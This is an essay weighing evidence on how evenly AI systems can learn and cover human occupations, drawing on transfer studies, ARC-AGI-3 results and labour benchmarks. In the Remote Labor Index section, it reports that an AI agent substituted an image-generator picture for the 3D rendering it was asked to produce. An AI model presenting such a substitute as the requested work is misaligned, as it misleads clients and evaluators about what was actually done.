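If evolution did much of the learning, 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP is too low an estimate of the computation needed to produce an adult mind. That would delay AGI, but it would widen the gap only if the inheritance were much more useful for some jobs than others, which may well be the case. Animals have been seeing, moving and judging one another's behaviour for hundreds of millions of years, whereas nobody did accounts until a few thousand years ago. A plumber uses inherited skill whenever he reaches behind a boiler. An AI without that inheritance might need far more training for plumbing than for accountancy, even though people learn the two about equally quickly.

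The handaxe argument is a good answer to the stronger forms of this objection. Evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for nuclear engineering, so whatever people inherit must be general enough to support it. Shulman adds that evolution is a wasteful way to learn, since each generation inherits only a little DNA and loses nearly everything its parents' brains learned. But this answer concerns new, abstract work, which has often proved easier for AI than people expected. It has little bearing on old skills such as using one's hands, where a head start from evolution would matter most.

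Other people also do part of the learning. A trainee's 4,000 hours don't include the work of the people who discovered what she is studying. Such knowledge can disappear if too few people pass it on. Shulman gives the example of Tasmania, whose small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. AI can learn from what people have written down, but in trades where people learn mainly by watching a colleague, it has to get the knowledge some other way.

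### A learner and a trained model

Even if the brain is as general as the argument claims, it is analogous to an AI that can learn any job, and the AI an employer uses may have stopped learning. In machine learning, learning a skill takes far more computation than using it. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith mentions, took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the 10^10 FLOP it used to classify a picture.

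A person who can do twenty jobs can almost certainly learn another, but a model with the same range may have been trained on all twenty. If Anyone Builds It explains that a language model is large enough to produce similar behaviour for many different reasons, with the machinery scattered across a thousand places in the network. If the model's skills for different jobs have little in common, its success at twenty is much weaker evidence that it can do a twenty-first. Such a model may lack the regularity that Yudkowsky and Soares see in human brains.

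The compute for extra jobs would still cost little. Developers could train a model for each occupation before releasing it, and if each occupation took a similar amount of compute, covering all 900 would take at most 5 times as much as covering 180. Even if AI needed 2,000 times as much practice as a person, so that each job took 8 million hours instead of 4,000, the limit would still be 5 times.

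Davidson's definition of coverage allows a year for putting AI to work, so a good learner would count as covering many jobs before it had learned them. A system that ran ten times as fast as a person could get through 4,000 hours of study in 17 days. If it needed 8 million hours of practice, 1,000 copies running at human speed and pooling what they learned could finish in about 11 months. Getting that much practice might be easy in programming, where copies can practise on their own and check their work automatically. It would be harder in plumbing, which would require 1,000 places with real pipes and customers willing to accept a beginner.

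## Whether current AI systems transfer skills and learn new work

If today's models had a core of general reasoning, teaching them one kind of work should make them better at many others. Researchers can test this by training a model further on a single subject and comparing its scores on unrelated tests before and after. Any improvement outside the subject is called transfer. Unlike correlations between benchmarks, this experiment can show whether improving one skill causes another to improve, because the researchers know what they changed.

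### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Most of these experiments use mathematics, since software can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at more than 20 models already tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies on the same mathematics problems by different methods. One copy imitated a larger model's worked solutions, while another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer.

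| Test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health care (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
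| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HalluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on all eight other tests, while imitation lowered it on six of them. This looks like good news for a core, but the size of the effect depends heavily on one test. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

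transferability index = average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics tests

The index for science, programming, planning and health care together is about 80%. Without the planning test, on which the score rose sixfold, it would be about 15%. Every trained copy scored between 65% and 70% on planning, whichever method the team used, so the original model may have failed mainly because it didn't answer in the expected form. Some of the losses may also be due to the form of the answers. A model that scores 2.3% on spotting invented facts, a yes-or-no task, has probably stopped giving answers that the grading software can read.

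What remains is a gain of 15 points in science, 11 in programming and 3 in health care, compared with 43 in competition mathematics.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. It compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. On average, the models improved by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and got worse by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in both.

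The team then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, after removing any that overlapped with the tests. One copy practised mathematics, another programming, and the third a mixture of knowledge-heavy subjects. The mathematics copy also improved at programming, but got worse on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Programming practice did not help with those subjects either. But when the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it, so whether transfer was positive or negative depended on the starting model.

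The copy that practised knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics but worse on knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the ingredients of structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning helps these models with mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this, since training on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Open-ended writing was harder to improve. It required a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers for quality, and the gains grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

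The two main experiments' results may differ because their models had different prior training. Huan's model had no separate training in reasoning, whereas Hu's had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. If practice at mathematics mostly teaches a habit, such as stopping to check a step, a model that already has the habit gains little from more practice. Huan and colleagues found some evidence for this. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how their model used logical words such as "But" and "So", and it altered the model's internal representations less than imitation did. In Hu's experiment, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened as training continued, which also suggests that the general benefit comes early and then runs out.

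Narrower studies also suggest that training transfers best to related skills. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers, reports that practice on mathematics answers also helped with choosing between programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that practised finding counterexamples to mathematical claims went from 13% to 65% on a standard mathematics test, which is a large gain, but on a closely related task.

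### Transfer or earlier training

Even positive results don't show that a model worked out programming from mathematics, because it had already been trained on a great deal of code before the experiment began. Hu's team could remove overlapping problems from the extra training, but not from the model's earlier training text. And if training on chat prompts improves a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems does, most of the mathematics must already have been in the model, and the extra training made it easier to use.

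This kind of improvement still counts towards task coverage, because an employer doesn't care whether the AI learned a skill last week or learned it earlier and only now became able to use it. But the improvement can extend only to work that the earlier training covered, so it is weak evidence that AI could learn an occupation nobody had written about.

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He had heard that every AI company has teams building practice environments for reinforcement learning, and he suspected that they take their ideas from the benchmarks on which they want to do well. He likened today's models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises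 for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. If the comparison holds, models' high scores are weak evidence of how well they would do work they haven't practised.

In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic said that its model Claude Fable 5.2 was much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It also beat most systems built specifically for robots. Handling objects is about as far from text as paid work gets, so this kind of transfer would seriously challenge the gradualist view. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and a model can practise many similar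 tasks without practising the ones in the test. A controlled study would have to train two copies of the model that differed only in whether their training included robots.

### Games without instructions

Tasks that are new to everyone avoid much of this difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games, to provide such tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar environments. It also says the foundation gave up on fixed puzzles because they became easier to overfit once developers had training data aimed at them.

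At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no explanation of the rules, objects or goal, and has to experiment to learn which squares belong together, what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve every game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. An AI scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than that level's median.

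When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best verified score on the foundation's unpublished set of games was 0.51%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

Astra also has a score of 99.9%, which many people quoted instead. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and uses the developer's own tools to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at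 several settings for how long the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scores much higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that widely shared comparisons set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both with the standard harness. That is still a large rise, 54.9 percentage points in under two months. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra.

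Results with a harness also make it less clear that Astra has an ability its predecessors lacked. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. With this harness, Sol's score on the published games went from 13% to 95%. The score is self-reported, the researchers could study those games beforehand, and they reran weak games with more reasoning and kept the better result. Even so, it suggests that Sol could already do most of the individual steps. Astra, by contrast, invented its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans. Much of Astra's jump may have come from learning to organise work that people previously had to organise for models. Gaining a single missing skill could produce a jump like that without any core of general reasoning.

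ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" and says that it has passed human parity on the benchmark's measure of efficiency. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. Keeping the games hidden protects only against memorising them. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and its score would then partly reflect practice.

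Measuring the gap from this rise would require knowing how much effective compute separates Sol from Astra. The rise does show that a score for learning unfamiliar rules can go from almost zero to more than half within six months, as someone who believes in a threshold would have predicted.

### Learning on the job

What Astra works out in one of these games doesn't change the model. People keep what they learn at work and build on it, an ability AI researchers call continual learning. Patel (2025) argued in a June essay that big companies get so little humanlike labour out of language models because the models lack this ability, not because managers are timid.

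He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up podcast transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which are short and involve only language. His human editors also had faults at first, but they improved by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. A model starts each session no better than it started the last. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next beginner, which he says would fail however good the advice was.

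Models can learn within a session. Patel found that if he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. Summarising a session can lose important details. A coding assistant sometimes undid an optimisation he had worked hard on with it because the session summary left out the reason for the change. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

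Sutskever similarly argues that developers should try to build a system that can learn new jobs, rather than a finished one that can already do every job, as the term AGI suggests. He points out that no human meets that standard, because people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest. He compares the system he would like to build to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, who knows little but can become a programmer or a doctor. He doubts that scaling today's models up a hundredfold would transform them, so he expects such a system to come from a new idea.

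In a reply to Patel, Greenblatt disagrees that the difference is so fundamental. He suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and AI is improving at both. He also thinks that other weaknesses limit AI first on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours, and he blamed poor planning and confusion more than an inability to learn. Patel's transcripts might be an unusual case.

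### How much experience a model needs

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. Sutskever argues that people are far more sample-efficient than current AI systems because a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, but it doesn't explain how little practice people need to learn something as recent as programming. He infers that the brain has a better way of learning.

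Sutskever thinks part of it is the ability to judge how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, but a model in ordinary reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until its final answer is scored. Researchers call an estimate of how well things are going a value function. Sutskever expects one to speed up learning, but says developers could get the same results more slowly without it.

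ARC-AGI-3 provides a rare direct comparison with people, and its results count against Sutskever's claim, at least for games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as a person. Before the benchmark came out, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. Sutskever was speaking about the models of 2025. His claim no longer holds for short games with consistent rules, but these results don't refute it for skills that take months to learn.

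Astra took few actions but used a lot of computation. That run cost $17,332, while the human players earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Greenblatt had given a reason to expect this combination. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as a person does, using the same amount of computation, a run of that size should produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. Since he expects no such leap, he concludes that AI will either learn less from each experience or need more computation to learn from it.

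### Why continual learning could be a threshold

Most occupations depend on learning at work, so AI that acquired this ability might suddenly become usable in many of them. Suppose a job requires work of quality 90 on a 100-point scale, and a new AI system starts at 60. Each week on the job closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 100. The system needs 69 weeks to reach 90 if that share is 2%, and 46 weeks if it is 3%. Davidson's definition of coverage allows a year, so this small increase in learning speed takes every job of this kind from uncovered to covered.

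Patel expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI when someone solves the problem, because copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and combine what they learn, which humans cannot do. One system would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and it might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. Sutskever thinks very rapid economic growth is possible once such learners exist, but he adds that the world is large, many parts of it move slowly, and some countries will restrict their use.

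How sharp the threshold is depends on how much jobs differ. In the same example, AI must close 1.3% of the distance each week in a job where it starts at 80, and 3.9% in a job where it starts at 20. If each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute doubles the speed of learning, AI covers that whole range in about 1.6 OOMs. If each OOM raises the speed by a fifth, it takes about 6. Both of these rates are invented, and there is no published measurement of how learning speed changes with effective compute.

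### Filling the gap with notes and retraining

Continual learning may also arrive gradually. Patel expected a broken early version before a good one, because companies release whatever they have. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that it would probably develop as learning within a session had, an ability that GPT-3 showed in 2020 and developers have been improving since. He thought human-level continual learning might need another 5 to 10 years, and no longer expected the first company to achieve it to dominate the market. One of the writers of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, also pictures a gradual start but a much quicker finish. Developers would retrain their models on workplace data every week and then every day, and AI doing AI research would soon find something better. He gave even odds for 2028.

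The harness results support the gradual version, because better memory raised scores without any change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect for Sol, using settings that keep earlier reasoning and condense long histories. But notes are ideally suited to a game whose rules fit on a page. Much of what an experienced nurse or negotiator knows has never been written down, and Patel's complaint about summaries applies fully to that knowledge.

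Retraining can teach models some of that knowledge, and companies have begun to sell retraining. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that the startup Trajectory had raised $45 million for a platform that collects feedback from a customer's workplace software and automatically retrains an open model on it. The legal AI company Harvey uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contracts. The account comes from Trajectory and includes no figures for how much the models improve. A direct test would compare an AI system's work in its first week in a job with its work after six months, and compare both with a human recruit's work over the same period.

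Retraining can make a model lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Huan's experiment, the copy that imitated mathematics solutions became much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting. A model that learns a firm's contracts by imitation might also forget other things the firm needs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" with a training method that he and Javed favour. Their new company, Oak Lab, has yet to show this at the scale of a leading language model.

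The remaining alternative is to teach models everything before they start. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes an industry that builds practice environments for web browsers and financial spreadsheets. Patel argues that nobody would need to prepare models for each piece of software if they were about to learn on the job, and that if they aren't, AGI isn't close. But developers could cover a lot of work without a general learner, because preparing a model for every common occupation may take only a few times as much compute as preparing it for a fifth of them. They can't prepare it for details specific to one employer, such as which client hates phone calls or why the accounts use two sets of codes. The model would have to learn those through notes and retraining, which will happen sooner in offices that write everything down than in workshops that don't.

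## How evenly current AI systems cover human work

Models will learn workplace details faster in some trades than in others, and they are already better at some trades than others. Since 2025, several research groups have measured these differences by giving AI systems work from dozens or hundreds of occupations. An AI system that does some kinds of work to a professional standard should be close to doing the rest if the gap between partial and full automation is narrow, and should lag far behind on some kinds if the gap is wide. In February 2026 the top scores on two of these tests were 74% and 4%, so the results depend a lot on which work the researchers choose.

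### Single tasks judged against experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations whose workers earn a combined $3 trillion a year. In each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, the OpenAI team chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those whose tasks were at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals judged whether the AI's work or a human expert's was better, with both unlabelled.

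Claude Opus 4.1 did best at first, producing work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

Someone who expects a narrow gap would have predicted something like this, with one model approaching experts in many occupations within months. But the overall score is an average, so it doesn't show how much performance varies between occupations. A model would score 75% if it matched the experts three quarters of the time in every occupation, or if it always matched them in 33 occupations and never did in the other 11. The second pattern is closer to what someone who expects a wide gap would predict.

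The choice of tasks also favours AI. GDPval leaves out physical work and anything that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. Each prompt contains all the necessary context, and models did worse when given less. The average task takes an expert seven hours, but the median for the public tasks is only 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). That paper adds 83 longer tasks from 36 more occupations, bringing the total to 80 occupations of the roughly 900 in O*NET.

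### Whole projects from freelancers

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, video games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

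Manus, the best agent in the first round, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total. Weighted by pay, as Davidson weights tasks, its score was 1.2%.

Newer models do much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best score rose sixfold in less than a year, but only part of the rise came from better models. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their work. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had these advantages, so comparing them is fairer, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

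These scores could be the start of a rapid rise, since another sixfold increase would take the best one to 95%. If the gap between partial and full automation is narrow, scores should rise that quickly, with architecture and animation catching up soon after writing. If it is wide, AI should finish the projects that suit it and then make slower progress on the rest. In 2025 the successes came mostly from a few kinds of work, including audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts. Fable 5's floor plans and animations are visibly better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would reject all three of the examples it published. This evidence fits a wide gap somewhat better, though scores this low are consistent with either view.

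### Why expert-level tasks don't add up to finished projects

Agents on the Remote Labor Index succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, so project length can't explain much of their failure. Lack of information doesn't explain it either, because both benchmarks supply everything the AI needs.

The type of output seems to matter more. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly require images, video, sound and 3D models, which are harder for AI to make and to check. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and render a picture of it. Its model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. AI judges can miss this kind of fault too. The Center for AI Safety built one that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.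 An agent that judges its own work equally poorly will submit work that a client would send back.

One bad part can also spoil a project. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing pieces in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. If a project had five independent parts and an agent did each one acceptably 74% of the time, all five parts would be acceptable in only 22% of such projects.

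Most office jobs are messier than either benchmark. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham discuss, tests AI on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The relevant files are mixed with half-finished and unrelated ones. Its tasks take an expert about two hours, far less than GDPval's average, but the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. The score is lower partly because the developer deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

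In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and left them to gather the context they needed. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

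These failures could point to a narrow gap or a wide one, depending on whether they have a common cause. If agents fail at architecture, animation and research planning because they are bad at checking their own work, fixing that weakness would raise coverage in all three, and the gap could be narrow even if there is no core of general reasoning. If each kind of work needs its own training, the gap is wide. The Center for AI Safety found that adding the critic agent improved results, but gave no figure for the improvement. The finding suggests that poor checking is at least partly a shared weakness.

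### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested directly whether AI improves at many kinds of work at the same time. They call it a crashing wave when AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, and a rising tide when it improves steadily across tasks generally.

A team at MIT took 6,648 tasks from O*NET and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of them, which were then answered by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People who had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or higher means a manager would accept the answer without changes, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. 60% of the answers were rated 7 or higher, and 27% were rated 9.

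Success depended only weakly on how long a task would take a person:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes a person needs)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software and research tasks and got a slope of −1.08, which is four times as steep. The table shows what each slope implies if the success rate on one-hour tasks is the same for both.

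| Time a person needs | MIT's text tasks (slope −0.27) | With METR's slope (−1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that AI is improving broadly across tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, and it rose at a similar pace on shorter and longer tasks. If that continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

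A rising tide could produce a narrow gap. In the MIT data, the length of task that AI can do at any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. A hundred hours is a thousand times as long as six minutes, or about ten doublings, so AI would reach a given success rate on 100-hour tasks only 27 months after reaching it on 6-minute tasks. Success rates also differ little between occupations. Counting only the parts that AI can do in text, they ranged from 50% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, a difference of about two years at the observed pace of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If every job required the same success rate and effective compute grew by one OOM a year, most of these tasks would become feasible within about 2 OOMs, a much smaller spread than someone who expects a wide gap would have predicted.

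However, these averages may hide tasks at which AI nearly always fails. A 60% success rate could mean that models reliably do 60% of tasks and always fail at the rest, or that they do every task correctly six times out of ten. An employer who needs 95% reliability could use the models for 60% of tasks in the first case, but for none in the second.

The study also leaves out the work where AI is probably weakest. It first used GPT-4 to exclude the 37% of O*NET tasks on which AI was estimated to save less than 10% of the time, such as mainly physical ones. Each remaining example had to include all the necessary information in about 150 words, and models could answer in at most 700. Much of a real 100-hour task consists of finding that information, so the long examples may be easier than their human times suggest. This would make the measured curve flatter than the true one.

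Models with over 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks, while newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Increasing model size may therefore widen the differences in performance between tasks, while better training may improve performance on all of them.

### Time horizons and reliability

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

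If a single general ability determined how long AI could work without failing, a time horizon measured on software would be a fair guide to other work. If the gap is wide, horizons should differ greatly between domains, or not be meaningful in some of them. The evidence here favours a wide gap. On the Remote Labor Index, the time-horizon model fits badly because success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Current agents can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. In the MIT data, about half of the job families show no statistically reliable link between task length and success. Anthropic's Economic Index report did find that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so that pattern isn't confined to METR's tasks. Even so, a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't imply that AI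 can do 16 hours of an architect's work.

Half of all attempts is also a low standard. Raising success from 50% to 80% means raising the log-odds by ln 4, or about 1.39, so

how many times shorter the task must be = 10^(1.39 ÷ slope)

With METR's slope of 1.08 (ignoring the minus sign), a task must be about 19 times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, so a 16-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 50 minutes at 80%. That probably exaggerates the difference for any one agent, because combining strong and weak agents in one estimate flattens the curve. With the constant failure rate that Ord once proposed, the horizon would shrink only to about 5 hours. In the MIT study, the best models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about five minutes, although they could do 90-minute tasks 60% of the time.

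If AI competence came from a core of general reasoning, reliability might soon follow, because an AI that understood a task could notice its own mistakes. Gradualists would expect a long period in which AI can often do a task but not dependably. The figures for models up to 2025 look more like what gradualists expect. However, they don't show how much effective compute it takes to get from 50% to 80%, which determines the effect on the gap between partial and full automation.

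### A profile of ten abilities

Tests of separate abilities also show this unevenness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It scores ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each out of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
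| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A gradualist would have predicted a profile like GPT-5's, with full marks in some abilities and zero in another. If a core of general intelligence had emerged between the two models, most of the weak abilities should have improved together. Scores for reasoning, vision and hearing rose from zero, but those for long-term memory and speed didn't change.

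People who expect a narrow gap can interpret the same table differently. Most jobs require learning at work, so the zero for storing memories could be limiting coverage almost everywhere, yet fixing it would barely change the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten abilities equally for a similar reason. He doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even if it could hold very few jobs.

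The scores also aren't directly tied to what people can do at work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper, proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. This would show whether a system's weakest faculty is just below the human median or far below it, but the paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

### AI research as an occupation

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. People still supervise that work. That same month, OpenAI reported that its agents needed human help with over half of the 4–8 hour tasks they completed successfully, according to the news site Help Net Security. Both figures are self-reported, and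 Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The two figures are compatible because an agent can lead a project and still need a person to step in. OpenAI's figure also covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and needed help with half of those successes, they would complete 30% on their own.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is about as steep as one would expect if the gap is narrow, in which case the rest of the occupation should follow soon. On the gradualist view, AI would take over the parts of research that are easy to check, and progress would slow as the remaining parts became more important. There are already signs of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code once took 60% of a project's time and reviewing it took 40%, even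 instant writing would make the project only 2.5 times as fast until reviewing sped up too.

AI research is also an unusually favourable case for automation, because it involves a lot of programming, happens almost entirely on computers, and is the occupation AI developers know best. Even if AI soon took over all of it, the gap between partial and full automation could still be wide, because automating nursing, plumbing and architecture might take many orders of magnitude more compute.

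### Why nobody can date the 20% point

None of these studies measures task coverage as Davidson defines it, which would require a pay-weighted sample of all cognitive work and a judgement about which workplaces could readily adopt the AI. Anthropic's Economic Index report probably comes closest. It estimates how much of each occupation Claude can do, taking into account Claude's success rate and the importance of each task, and found that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. But it weights tasks by their importance within a job rather than by pay across the economy, and its success rates don't measure how readily workplaces could adopt Claude.

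Rough estimates from existing studies differ on whether AI has reached 20% coverage. In the MIT study, 63% of O*NET tasks passed the initial filter and models succeeded at 60% of the sample, which suggests that AI can do about 38% of all tasks. If employers require even 80% reliability, the same data imply that 2025 models could do little beyond tasks that take a few minutes, so coverage was probably far below 20%. A later model scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, but that figure covers only freelance projects that suit the benchmark. AI could therefore have reached the start of the gap in 2025, or it may not have reached it yet.

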